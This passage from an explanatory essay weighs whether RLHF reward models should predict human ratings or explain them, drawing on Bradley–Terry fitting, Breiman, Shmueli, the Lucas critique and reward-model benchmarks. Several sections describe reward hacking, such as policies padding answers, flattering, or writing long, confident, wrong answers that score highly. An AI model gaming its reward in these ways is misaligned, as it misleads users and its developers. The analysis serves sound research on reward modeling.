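# Should reward models predict human ratings or explain them?

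## What a reward model learns and what it is used for

A reward model scores the outputs of an AI system. Developers train it on human judgments of such outputs, then use its scores to train another model, usually a chatbot. People called raters compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to score the preferred kind higher, and the chatbot's training then favors answers with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model trained on these scores is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions.

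Developers can train a reward model to predict how people would rate a response or to capture why they would rate it that way. Much of the pipeline doesn't require choosing between these aims, but the choice matters once responses no longer resemble the ones people rated.

### Collecting the comparisons

Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, explains that people are asked to compare answers because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) adds that example answers written by people are too expensive to gather at scale.

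For example, a user asks how many days February will have in 2100. Response A gives 28, with a paragraph explaining that century years are leap years only when they are divisible by 400. Response B is just "29". A rater sees both side by side and picks A.

In most interfaces, raters also mark how strong their preference is, often on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Some early work used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties. Developers commonly discard the strength before training and keep only the winner. Meta used it for Llama 2, training the reward model to give a wider gap in score where the preference was stronger, but the Llama 3 team dropped the idea when the gains shrank. Preference data is expensive, and Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000. The responses should also come from the current family of models, since comparisons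 of other models' answers are less useful for training it.

Instructions to raters can be intricate, yet they often don't specify which factors to weigh. According to *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), people who collect preference data often think it is not their place to tell raters this, especially when the raters are experts. They leave the reward model to learn the factors from the raters' choices, so the dataset has no record of why a rater preferred one response to another.

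The choices are noisy too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember things about their users, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small and many preferences were slight, but this inconsistency limits how accurately any model can predict the choices. If we ignore ties and assume that every choice has the same chance of a slip, 68% agreement means that people pick their usual side 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), so even a perfect predictor of these raters would be right in about 80% of cases. If slips are more common in the hard pairs, that limit is lower.

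### Turning comparisons into scores

The standard reward model is a language model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number, the reward r. To connect rewards with choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with a gap of zero giving 50%. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, derives the training loss from it by maximum likelihood, that is, by looking for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. For each comparison the loss is

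loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the model currently scores the long answer about February (A) at 1.2 and the short one (B) at 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model gives A a 69% chance of being preferred. The rater did pick A, so the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the rater had picked B, it would have been 1.17. Training lowers the loss by widening the gap, and the size of the gradient on each score is the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, here 0.31. If one step moved A up and B down by that amount, the scores would be 1.51 and 0.09, the probability 81% and the loss 0.22. In a real network, the step changes the scores by changing the weights, so it also changes the scores of other responses that resemble A or B in the model's internal representation. This is how a reward model learns to score responses nobody has rated.

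Comparisons identify only differences in reward, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, points out. If two answers score 1.2 and 0.4, adding 100 to both scores leaves the difference at 0.8. Since raters compare answers to the same prompt, the added constant can vary from prompt to prompt. Scores of 3 for an answer about leap years and 2 for a poem therefore don't show that the answer is better than the poem.

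A more serious problem is that the data fit many different explanations of a rater's choice. The reward model's final layer computes a weighted sum of the features that the language model extracts from the text, and even a model as small as the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA has 4,096 of them. Responses A and B differ in length, correctness, tone, whether they give a reason, and many other ways that have no name, but the rater's choice provides only one bit of information. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) points out that the Bradley–Terry fit treats all these differences as equally plausible reasons for the choice. People find some reasons more plausible than others. For example, if they heard that a student chose Brown University over Penn State, people wouldn't think alphabetical order had anything to do with it.

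A generative reward model receives instructions, the user's request and two responses, then writes a critique and a verdict. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes how to turn this into a numerical score by taking the log-probability that the model assigns to the verdict "A". In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges that write critiques alongside "Answer-Only" judges, which give a verdict with no critique. The critique-writing judges were rewarded for reaching the right verdict and had no reference critique to copy, so they could write anything in the critique. NVIDIA used a 550-billion-parameter generative reward model to help train its language model Nemotron 3 Ultra, and released the two together. The company's model card, which FriendliAI reproduces, describes a helpfulness score for each of two responses and a ranking score. The model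 can also judge by principles that the user supplies.

### Training a policy on the scores

In the classic setup the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the policy a little toward whatever scored well. Left alone, this drifts into odd territory, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage. The policy then maximizes

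expected reward − τ × (divergence from the reference policy)

The best policy under this objective gives each response its old probability times e^(r/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The unknown constant in the rewards cancels in the rescaling, so it doesn't affect the policy, but the gaps between rewards can change it a lot. Suppose the old policy answered the February question with A and B equally often, and the rewards are 1.2 and 0.4. With τ at 0.5, the new policy gives A 83% of the time. With τ at 0.1, it gives A 99.97% of the time, although the reward gap stood for only a 69% chance that A would win one comparison. The same would happen if the gap were a mistake.

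Best-of-N sampling uses the scores without changing the policy. It draws several responses and returns the one with the highest reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and fits the policy directly to the comparisons, using the same Bradley–Terry assumption. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers often use that program instead of a learned reward. They still use learned rewards for qualities that no program can check, such as tone or helpfulness. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, a guide to training that model, describes a pipeline that combines checkable rewards, RLHF and imitation of specialized teacher models.

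Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns high scores in ways that do not serve the designers' goals. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list padding and flattery among the common forms. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They call a proxy reward "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward, and they proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that such a strict standard is of little use. It proposes that a definition first specify what makes a proxy reasonable, since a reward that was never related to the goal is just a bad reward, and then set a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred.

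Liu and colleagues write the true value of a response as the learned reward plus an error. It helps to split that error in two. Let u be the true value, r the learned reward, and h the score that would reproduce what raters actually say about every response, familiar or not. Then

u − r = (h − r) + (u − h)

The term h − r is the reward model's error in predicting the raters, and u − h is the raters' own error. Suppose a policy trained on pairs like the February one starts to write long, confident, wrong answers that score highly. Raters might reject these answers if they saw them, in which case the model predicts badly because the long answers in its training data were all correct. Or raters might approve of them, because few people check the leap-year rule, in which case the model predicts well. The scores alone don't show which case it is. Collecting more ratings of the new answers would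 correct the model's error in the first case but reinforce the raters' error in the second.

### Predicting a rating and explaining it

The predictive goal is to match the ratings people would give to new responses. Developers usually measure success by held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons kept out of training that the model ranks as the rater did. The model gets the February pair right if it scores A higher. Its accuracy is the same whether the score depends on the number 28 or on the paragraph around it, as long as correct answers and long ones keep occurring together.

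The explanatory goal is to capture what produced the ratings, and here the word "explain" covers different things.

Explaining a rating can mean finding the features of the response that caused it. Suppose a rater picks response A, which is long and correctly answers 28, over response B, which answers 29. To test whether correctness or length caused the choice, one could add a paragraph defending 29 to B, cut A down to the number alone, and ask the rater again. If the rater picks 28 every time, correctness was the cause and length was a spurious feature, one that goes along with high ratings without producing them. Ordinary preference data contains few such edits. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) extracted readable features from seven datasets and estimated how the odds of winning vary with each one, holding length constant. On the public comparison site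 LMArena, Markdown formatting was associated with a win rate 19 points higher, but they cannot be sure that such features affect the choice causally. No analysis can recover a preference about something that never varies within a pair, such as correctness when both answers are always correct.

An explanation can also cover the rater's values and errors. This rater may care about accuracy and have known the rule. Or they may care about accuracy but not have known the rule, and have taken the paragraph as a sign that someone had looked it up. Or they may simply like thorough answers. All three raters would choose A. Telling them apart requires a behavioral model, an assumption about how values turn into choices, including mistaken ones. The simplest in common use multiplies the reward gap by a reliability β, so that P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B))). Under this model, a careful rater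 with β = 1 who sees a gap of 0.8 and a careless one with β = 0.5 who sees a gap of 1.6 both choose A 69% of the time, so their choice rates don't distinguish them. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer what an agent values from its behavior, have worked on this problem for decades.

Some ratings may not reflect any value the rater holds. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) place ratings on a spectrum from settled preferences, through preferences people make up on the spot, to answers people give only because the form requires one. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Even consistent raters may judge different things, since one may always read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive".

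Finally, an explanation can be the reason a rater states, such as the note "A is correct" beside a choice of A. Such reasons are easy to collect and read, but people can't always report accurately why they chose as they did. Movva and colleagues used a method that found features in each pair of responses without seeing the raters' written explanations. They then had a language model check 5,000 of those explanations against the features found in the same pair. About 60% matched at least one of four features, compared with 33% for four features picked at random from those absent in the pair. The stated reasons clearly carry information, but it is hard to tell how much of the mismatch comes from the raters and how much from terse notes or a crude set of features.

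These explanations can differ and still all be true. Suppose the rater wants accuracy, did not know the rule and trusted the paragraph. The feature that caused the choice was length, the value behind it was accuracy, the error was mistaking length for accuracy, and the stated reason was correctness. Reward models built on these four explanations would each treat a long, wrong answer differently.

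### Explaining the raters and explaining the reward model

The discussion so far concerns why people chose as they did. Why the reward model gives a particular score is a separate question, and the word "interpretable" tends to obscure the difference. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) studies the reward model. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses another network's internal activity as a small number of active features. A language model then labels each feature from the texts that activate it. One feature responded to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect, and another to calculation and programming. These features are evidence of what the reward model detects in a text, but the raters might have had something else in mind.

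Explaining a reward model's scores does not necessarily explain the raters' choices, and the reverse is also true. A rater may choose the February answer because it is correct, while the reward model scores it on its length. A flawless account of the model's internals would then identify length as the reason for the score, but that would not explain the rater's choice. Conversely, researchers may know exactly why the raters chose as they did and still have fitted a model that ignores those reasons. Movva and colleagues' readable features, which describe the data, recover on average 67% of the improvement over chance that a conventional reward model achieves. The rest of what that model uses to predict choices has not yet been labeled. A generative reward model's critique is hard to classify because it reads like a rater's reason, but the model wrote it, and it needs checking even as a description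 of how the model reached its verdict.

Whether any of this should change how developers build reward models depends on how the models perform in use, including their generalization, exploitability and auditability. Generalization is whether a model still ranks responses as raters would when the responses differ from those in the training comparisons. A policy in training searches for whatever scores well, which can include responses that benefit from the model's mistakes or the raters'. Exploitability is how far the policy's scores can rise before its responses stop getting better. Auditability is whether a person can find out what a score rests on, such as the length of a paragraph, and correct the problem before a policy learns to write long paragraphs that are false.

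## How statistics separates explaining from predicting

Long before reward models existed, statisticians argued about whether to predict or explain. They also worked out when a model that omits a real cause predicts better than the true model, and why that advantage shrinks with more data.

### Breiman's two cultures

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, pictured nature as a black box that turns inputs x into responses y. People in the "data modeling culture" assume a form for the inside of the box, such as a linear or logistic regression, then estimate its parameters and draw conclusions from them. People in the "algorithmic modeling culture" treat the inside as unknown. They look for any function that predicts y well from x, and judge it by its accuracy on held-out data. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture and 2% to the second. Anyone who ranks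 reward models by held-out accuracy is working in the second, although the Bradley–Terry formula is a data model of how people choose.

Breiman objected that conclusions from a fitted model describe the model's mechanism, and apply to nature only if the model imitates nature well. Standard checks often fail to detect a poor imitation. In a simulated regression with seven inputs, they didn't reject a straight-line model until the true relation was extremely curved. Very different models can also fit equally well, which Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses tell different stories about the same incident. Someone choosing the best five of 30 variables has about 140,000 equations to compare, and many will usually come within 1% of the lowest error while attributing the outcome to different variables.

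One of Breiman's examples used 19 measurements on each of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Predicting that every patient survives is wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression was wrong 17.4% of the time, and its coefficients singled out variables 7 and 11. A random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote, was wrong 12.3% of the time and singled out variables 12 and 17. Breiman concluded that more accurate models give more reliable information about the mechanism, so statisticians should get the predictions right before they look for the reasons behind them.

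I think the example supports this only in part. Variables 12 and 17 were highly correlated. The forest had an error rate of 14.3% with either one alone, and using both did not lower it. The forest identified the predictive variables, but we can't infer from its accuracy which of the two affects survival, or whether either does. The same problem arises in preference data when length and correctness nearly always occur together.

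The journal printed replies alongside the paper. The statistician David Cox accepted that a black box can be the better choice when new cases closely resemble the old ones, as in real-time flood forecasting. But people often want predictions about quite different conditions, such as how cancer rates would change if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. Cox thought such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman agreed, at least where the data are too thin to settle the question. Bruce Hoadley warned in another reply that accuracy on a test sample doesn't guarantee accuracy on future samples. Breiman proposed collecting data in the new context and using them to build the model. Reward model developers do this when they gather fresh comparisons of their latest policy's answers.

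### Shmueli's four contrasts

Breiman hardly discussed causes. In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (2020), Judea Pearl, a leading theorist of causal inference, recalls that he first read Breiman's paper as an attempt to separate models that describe data from models of the process that generates them. Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) explicitly draws a similar distinction, based on the modeler's goal. Explanatory modeling uses statistical models to test causal explanations, while predictive modeling applies a model or algorithm to data to predict new observations.

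Explaining and predicting are different goals because theories are about things that nobody measures directly. Shmueli calls these things constructs. Helpfulness is a construct, while a rater's click on response A is a measurement. Suppose a theory holds that one construct causes another through some function F. A researcher has only the measurements X and Y, and fits a function f to them. If the aim is to explain, the researcher uses the data to estimate an f that matches F as closely as possible. If the aim is to predict, f is a means of guessing Y, and any f that gives good guesses will do.

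Shmueli describes four contrasts that follow from this, the first between causation and association. An explanatory f represents X causing Y, while a predictive f only has to capture their association. Response length is a good predictor of ratings as long as it correlates with whatever raters respond to.

Researchers who want to explain build f from a theory so that they can interpret its coefficients, while those who want to predict often let the data determine it. Shmueli's example is a contest Netflix launched in 2006, offering $1 million for predictions of its users' film ratings that were at least 10% more accurate than its own. A team from AT&T, later part of the winning group, found that knowing which films a user had chosen to rate improved its predictions, regardless of the scores. Details such as actors and directors didn't improve the team's well-tuned models, though the team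 thought these details could explain some of the users' behavior. The team got its best results by blending many models. Someone trying to explain why people like films would need the details about actors and directors, and would avoid a blend that nobody can interpret.

Explanation is also retrospective, so it can use information that isn't available when a prediction is made. The barrel affects a wine's quality and so belongs in an explanation of it, but a forecaster can't use it while the grapes are still on the vine. Similarly, a rater's written comment may help explain a past choice, but no such comment exists when a reward model scores a new response.

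The last contrast, between bias and variance, is the one that lets a wrong model win.

### When a wrong model predicts better

Suppose that a response with features x gets the rating y = f(x) + ε. Here f(x) is the average rating that raters would give such a response, and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². A developer fits a model to a sample of ratings, and it predicts f̂(x). A different sample would have produced a different f̂, so let m(x) be the average prediction over all possible samples. The error on a new rating is then

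y − f̂(x) = ε + [f(x) − m(x)] + [m(x) − f̂(x)]

Now square both sides and take the average. The cross terms vanish, because the noise in a new rating is independent of the old sample and averages zero, and the last bracket also averages zero. This leaves

expected squared error = σ² + [m(x) − f(x)]² + Var(f̂(x))

A model's expected squared error is the sum of noise, squared bias and variance. No model can reduce the noise, which includes raters choosing differently on different days. Bias is the error that remains after averaging the model's predictions over many samples, and variance comes from fitting the model to only one. People who want to explain concentrate on removing bias, while those who want to predict minimize the sum, so they will accept some bias if it lowers variance by more than it raises squared bias.

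Raters' shared mistakes are part of f, not a separate term. If most raters approve of long, wrong answers, a model with no bias and no variance would predict that approval perfectly.

To see when leaving out a real cause helps, suppose the true model is linear, with ratings y = X₁β₁ + X₂β₂ + ε, and that X₂ holds q predictors the developer might drop. In a linear regression, each estimated coefficient adds σ² to the variance, summed over the n responses in the sample. Dropping q predictors therefore saves qσ². The cost is the part of X₂β₂ that the remaining predictors can't reproduce. The matrix H₁ = X₁(X₁ᵀX₁)⁻¹X₁ᵀ projects onto those remaining predictors, so the missing part is (I − H₁)X₂β₂, and its squared length is the added bias. Dropping the predictors improves the predictions when

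qσ² > β₂ᵀX₂ᵀ(I − H₁)X₂β₂

Shmueli takes this condition from *The Use of Simplified or Misspecified Models* (Wu, Harris and McAuley, 2007). It favors the smaller model when ratings are noisy, when the dropped predictors have weak effects, when they are highly correlated with the predictors that remain, and when the sample is small.

For example, suppose the predictors are length and correctness, both standardized to mean zero and variance one, with a correlation of 0.9. The noise variance is 4, and correctness has a true effect of 0.2. If the developer drops correctness, the left side is 4. Length leaves 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 of the variation in correctness unexplained, so the right side is 0.2² × 0.19 × n, or 0.0076n.

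| Ratings (n) | Left side | Right side | Expected squared error, length only | Expected squared error, both predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 0.38 | 4.088 | 4.160 |
| 5,000 | 4 | 38 | 4.008 | 4.002 |

With 50 ratings, dropping correctness helps. With 5,000 it hurts, and the switch comes at about 526.

The condition doesn't include the effect of length, so we can set that effect to zero. Raters then care only about correctness, yet with 50 ratings, a model that uses only length predicts better than one that uses both length and correctness. A model that uses only correctness would predict better than either, but the developer would have to know which predictor to keep.

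The errors in the table are almost the same because noise makes up nearly all of them. The models differ much more on an unusual response, such as one that is one standard deviation longer than average and one standard deviation less correct. Its true expected rating is 0.2 below average, but the length-only model predicts about 0.18 above. With 5,000 ratings, the expected squared distance from the true value is 0.145 for the length-only model and 0.016 for the model with both predictors. This difference would barely show up in ordinary held-out data, because such responses are rare there.

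In this example, the condition means dropping correctness if its true effect is smaller than the standard error of its estimate, which is 0.65 with 50 ratings and 0.065 with 5,000. Hjort (2026), in *Estimation in moderately misspecified models*, derives a general large-sample version. If the truth lies within a "tolerance radius" of a simple model, that model gives more precise estimates of any quantity than a model with one more parameter. The radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Hjort's examples include logistic regression, and the Bradley–Terry model is a logistic regression when the reward is a weighted sum of features.

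Large preference datasets therefore weaken the case for leaving out a real cause. With tens of thousands of comparisons, even small effects are usually worth estimating, provided that one feature sometimes occurs without the other. If length and correctness had a correlation of 0.999, the developer would need about 50,000 ratings before including correctness improved predictions. If they always occurred together, no number of ratings would be enough. In the original example, one long, wrong answer like the one just described provides about 19 times as much information about the separate effect of correctness as a typical response does, so the choice of responses to rate can matter more than the number rated.

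A neural reward model also estimates far more than two coefficients, so a dataset that is huge for this example may still be small for the network. Brad Efron, another of Breiman's commentators, argued that models with enormous numbers of parameters must succeed because of some form of bias, even if it is hard to see where the bias enters.

### Relations that fail when the policy changes

Economists ran into a related problem when they used models of past behavior to advise governments. Some of their models are structural, meant to recover the preferences, beliefs and constraints behind what people do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes reduced-form work as looking for causal effects without recovering the full structural model. Both approaches can explain something about behavior. A reduced-form study of raters might establish that adding a paragraph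 raises a response's chance of winning. A structural model would also specify what the raters value and what they believe the paragraph shows, so it could be used to answer more questions, but only if its assumptions about raters hold.

Rawat contrasts the "inference culture" of economics with the "control culture" of reinforcement learning, where engineers typically take the objective as given and work out how to act. RLHF involves both, since developers have to infer the objective from raters before they can train a policy to pursue it.

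In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that a model can forecast well and still be useless for choosing between government policies. The model's coefficients summarize decisions people made based on what they expected at the time. A new policy changes those expectations, so people decide differently and the coefficients change. This argument became known as the Lucas critique.

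One of Lucas's examples is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for output and employment to be higher when inflation is higher. Lucas imagined sellers who see the price of their own product but not the general price level. When all prices rise faster than expected, each seller mistakes part of the rise for stronger demand for their own product, and produces more. Suppose that output exceeds its trend by half of any unexpected inflation, and that sellers expect 2% inflation because that has been the average. In a year with 4% inflation, output will be 1% above trend. An economist who fits a line to many such years might advise the government to hold inflation at 4% to raise output permanently. But once sellers expect 4%, the gain disappears. The line described the past correctly, and would have kept forecasting well if the government had not changed its policy.

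The errors can be large. Economists had estimated the effect of investment tax credits by assuming firms treat every change as permanent. But a firm that expects a credit to disappear has an extra reason to invest now. Lucas calculated that a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one could stimulate about 4.5 times as much investment as the standard method implied. The remedy was to model how people's decisions depend on the policy. Lucas thought this could work for policies that follow rules people understand, but saw no way to forecast the response to arbitrary, unannounced changes.

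In RLHF, training a new policy is similar to changing a government policy. While the old policy's long answers are mostly correct, raters who can't check the facts may reasonably treat length as a sign of care. If the new policy pads all its answers, length stops being a sign of correctness, but a reward model fitted to the old comparisons will still reward length. This resembles Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people target it. Padding changes the responses, while Lucas was concerned with people changing their behavior. Raters may change their behavior too, if they notice the padding and stop trusting length. A model that represented what raters value and why they trusted length could in principle anticipate this. Lucas's critique doesn't show that every fitted relation will fail or that any particular structural model is right.

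### Hidden variables in a wrong model

Jacob Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, explains why estimating the causes of fitted relations, such as a rater's values, can fail even when the resulting model predicts well. This approach is a natural response to the worry that fitted relations break. Values are a latent variable, which means they never appear in the data and researchers have to infer them.

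Steinhardt calls a model well-specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true distribution of the data. Under some technical conditions, maximizing such a model's predictive accuracy on unlimited data recovers the right parameters. If no setting reproduces the true distribution, the model is misspecified, and the parameters that predict best may depend on where the data came from.

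Steinhardt illustrates this by fitting a straight line to the curve y = x². If the data are spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 1, the best line has a slope of 1 and accounts for about 94% of the variation in y. But at x = 3 it predicts 2.8, while the true value is 9. If the data had come from between 2 and 3, the best slope would have been 5, because the curve has no single slope. More data from the same range would only give a more precise estimate of the same line, so this isn't overfitting, in which a model fits the noise in a small sample.

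A more flexible model, such as a neural network, could fit this curve. But it couldn't show how the curve behaves where there are no data, or supply a variable that nobody recorded.

In Steinhardt's second example, a researcher fits a model to people's purchases to infer how much they value different drinks. People like cold drinks on warm days, but the data don't include the temperature. The model may attribute the weather's effect to another variable that varies with it. For instance, if shops charged more for cold drinks in summer, the model might estimate that higher prices make them more attractive. Its estimates of people's preferences may become less certain in general. Or it may estimate that the drinks are closer in value than they are, and treat choices caused by the weather as random.

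The Bradley–Terry formula can illustrate the last effect. Suppose people choose a cold drink over a hot one 95% of the time on warm days and 15% of the time on cool days, and there are equally many of each. Overall they choose the cold drink 55% of the time, so a model without the weather estimates a gap in value of ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, which suggests that people are nearly indifferent. The real gaps are 2.94 on warm days and −1.73 on cool ones. The model predicts the overall share exactly while warm and cool days are equally common, but in a heat wave it would still predict 55% when the true share is 95%.

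A rater's knowledge could play the same role as the weather. Suppose half the raters know the leap-year rule and prefer a short, correct answer to a long, wrong one 95% of the time, while the other half don't know the rule and prefer the correct answer 15% of the time. The fitted reward gap is again 0.20, though neither group is close to indifferent and all the raters may value accuracy equally. The fitted number therefore need not measure what raters value, even if it is called a "utility" or a "value". Steinhardt and Owain Evans raise the same problem for inverse reinforcement learning.

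Steinhardt proposes keeping prediction as the test but making it harder. A good parameter value should predict well in many different situations, including ones in which someone has deliberately intervened. The model would then have to be right about any part of a person's values that could affect a choice in one of those situations. Steinhardt concedes that it is less clear how to train a model this way, since we typically don't observe those situations.

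### Two dimensions

Shmueli treats explanation and prediction as two separate dimensions rather than opposite ends of a line, so every model has some amount of each. Ptolemaic astronomy predicts well enough that navigators used it until recently, although its account of the heavens is wrong. Darwin's theory of evolution is a great scientific advance, although Shmueli counts it among the explanatory models that researchers can't test for predictive accuracy. Shmueli recommends that researchers choose their main goal first, since it affects every later step, and then report how well the model both explains and predicts.

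Held-out accuracy measures how well a reward model predicts ratings but not how well it explains them, since a model that relies on length can score as well as one that relies on correctness. Improving one needn't worsen the other. In the regression example, a developer with 50 ratings has to choose between the more accurate model and the one that includes the real cause, but with 5,000 ratings the model that includes the real cause is also the more accurate one.

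## The case for predicting ratings

The main advantage of predicting ratings is that anyone can check the predictions. If a reward model predicts that raters will prefer the long answer about February 2100, a developer can show people both answers and see which they choose. If they choose the other one, the developer can use the comparison to train a better version of the model.

A claim about the values behind a rater's choice is harder to check than a prediction of the choice, because it depends on a behavioral model. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Whether the blow reveals anything about the pilot's values depends on what went on in the pilot's mind. A video of the cockpit doesn't record that, so the designer of the behavioral model has to decide. Developers can test some predictions of a theory of the rater, but rival theories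 often make the same predictions, and developers who only want to predict ratings don't have to choose between them.

Most reward models already predict human ratings. Lambert notes that reward modeling and inverse reinforcement learning address the same basic problem, but with methods so different that people often treat them as separate fields.

### A policy needs a ranking

Doubling every reward, or cubing it, wouldn't change which response best-of-N sampling returns. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue from this that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order. If u is the true value of a response and r the learned reward, then for any two responses A and B of different value we need

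(r(A) − r(B)) × (u(A) − u(B)) > 0

A reward model is order-consistent if it ranks responses in the right order. This requires less than accurately predicting the probability that a rater will prefer one response to another, and much less than explaining the rater's psychology.

The argument is weaker when developers train a policy with a divergence penalty, because the sizes of the gaps between rewards then affect how far the policy shifts. But if the ranking is correct, the average true value for a given prompt still can't fall, because the factor e^(r/τ) rises with the reward and makes better responses more likely relative to worse ones.

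Developers never see the true ranking, because raters make mistakes. Sun and colleagues assume that a rater is more likely to pick the better response when the gap in value is larger, and picks the worse one at most half the time. If raters pick the better of two summaries 60% of the time, the best prediction is still that they will pick the better one. A model that always predicted this would be only 60% accurate on held-out ratings, but its ranking would be perfect. So with enough data, random mistakes needn't distort the ranking, and developers don't need to know what causes them.

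The paper's formal guarantee applies only if the model agrees with more than 85% of the raters' choices, but even a perfect predictor of the ten people in the memory study would have agreed with about 80%. The guarantee also assumes that raters don't share mistakes, and a perfect predictor would reproduce any shared mistakes in its ranking.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the Bradley–Terry formula is necessary by comparing it with an ordinary classifier. The classifier takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. Its output is used as the reward. The researchers ran more than 12,000 setups, covering six language models, two datasets, and different amounts and qualities of labels. Existing reward models supplied the labels in place of human raters, with random mistakes added. Each new reward model then picked the response it scored highest out of 500, and the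 existing reward model scored that response.

The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as the share of wrong labels rose from 5% to 38%. Bradley–Terry won when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The classifiers' advantage with noisy labels is surprising because the simulated raters followed the Bradley–Terry formula, choosing correctly with probability σ(β × gap). The length-only regression won in similar circumstances. But the simulated raters had no biases beyond those of the stand-in, which also did the final scoring, so the experiments can't show what happens when raters systematically prefer the wrong thing.

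Comparing responses to different prompts also helped, especially when the responses to any one prompt were of similar quality. The stand-in could score everything on one scale, but it's less clear that a person could sensibly compare an answer about leap years with a poem.

### Theories that predicted worse

A good theory doesn't always give good predictions, and Steinhardt and Evans cite language modeling as an example. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees, in which words combine into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. In "the keys to the cabinet are missing", the verb is plural because its subject is "keys". An n-gram model ignores this structure and predicts each word from the few words before it, so it might predict "is" after "cabinet" if "keys" is too far back. Yet before today's large language models, models that treated text as a sequence predicted it better than models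 built around trees. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that the trees helped only in unusual sentences, which contribute little to an average score. They think a correct theory of human behavior could predict less accurately than a cruder model for the same reason.

Neural networks have since replaced n-gram models in turn. Today's language models can take thousands of words into account, and they easily handle sentences like the one about the keys. They learn by predicting text, with no built-in grammar, yet researchers have found much of the tree structure of sentences encoded in their internal activity.

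A reward model might likewise learn to track accuracy because raters care about it, without anyone programming it to. But language models train on trillions of words, far more data than anyone has on preferences. Rare cases also matter more for a reward model, because training will push the policy toward whatever rare responses the reward model overrates.

Raters' own explanations don't always improve predictions. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) trained several reward models on the same set of about 6,800 comparisons. On RewardBench, a standard test, a model that learned to write out the raters' reasons before its verdict scored 88.1%. A model that learned only the verdict scored 90.0%, and a Bradley–Terry model that used the strength of each preference scored 92.7%. They caution that the dataset was small and the reasons unstructured.

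### Accuracy on current benchmarks

The best evidence for prediction comes from Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained with the plain Bradley–Terry loss. The strongest has 8 billion parameters, and its training data came from a collection of 40 million comparisons. The table compares its accuracy with that of the best earlier open model they tested, which is almost nine times as large.

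| Benchmark | Task | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B, 40M pairs) | INF-ORM (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Pick the better response in chat, safety and reasoning | 97.8 | 95.1 |
| RewardBench 2 | Pick the best of several responses, some very similar | 86.5 | 76.5 |
| PPE Preference | Match the votes of people using a public chatbot site | 79.8 | 64.2 |
| PPE Correctness | Pick the answer that is verifiably correct | 87.2 | 64.4 |
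| RMB | Match judgments by GPT-4 that people have checked | 89.3 | 70.5 |
| RM-Bench | Judge substance despite differences in style | 96.0 | 75.4 |
| JudgeBench | Pick the correct answer to a hard question | 83.4 | 70.2 |

These scores have held up well. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) compared about 20 models on the last six benchmarks. A weaker member of the Skywork-V2 family came first with an average of 76.9%, while the team's own best model averaged 66.2%.

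Of these benchmarks, only PPE Preference directly measures how well a model predicts ordinary people's votes, and the Skywork model gets its lowest score there. A low score is to be expected if people choose inconsistently. Several of the other benchmarks measure whether the model picks the correct answer, but a model that accurately predicts raters who make mistakes should sometimes pick the wrong one.

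The original RewardBench has also become less informative. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes it as close to saturation, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that raising scores above about 80% often didn't improve results on newer tests. Training data can also overlap with the test. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the developers of one leading dataset had to remove 4,957 pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts. Even on a good benchmark, a high score is only weak evidence that a reward model will train a good policy.

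### What more data has achieved

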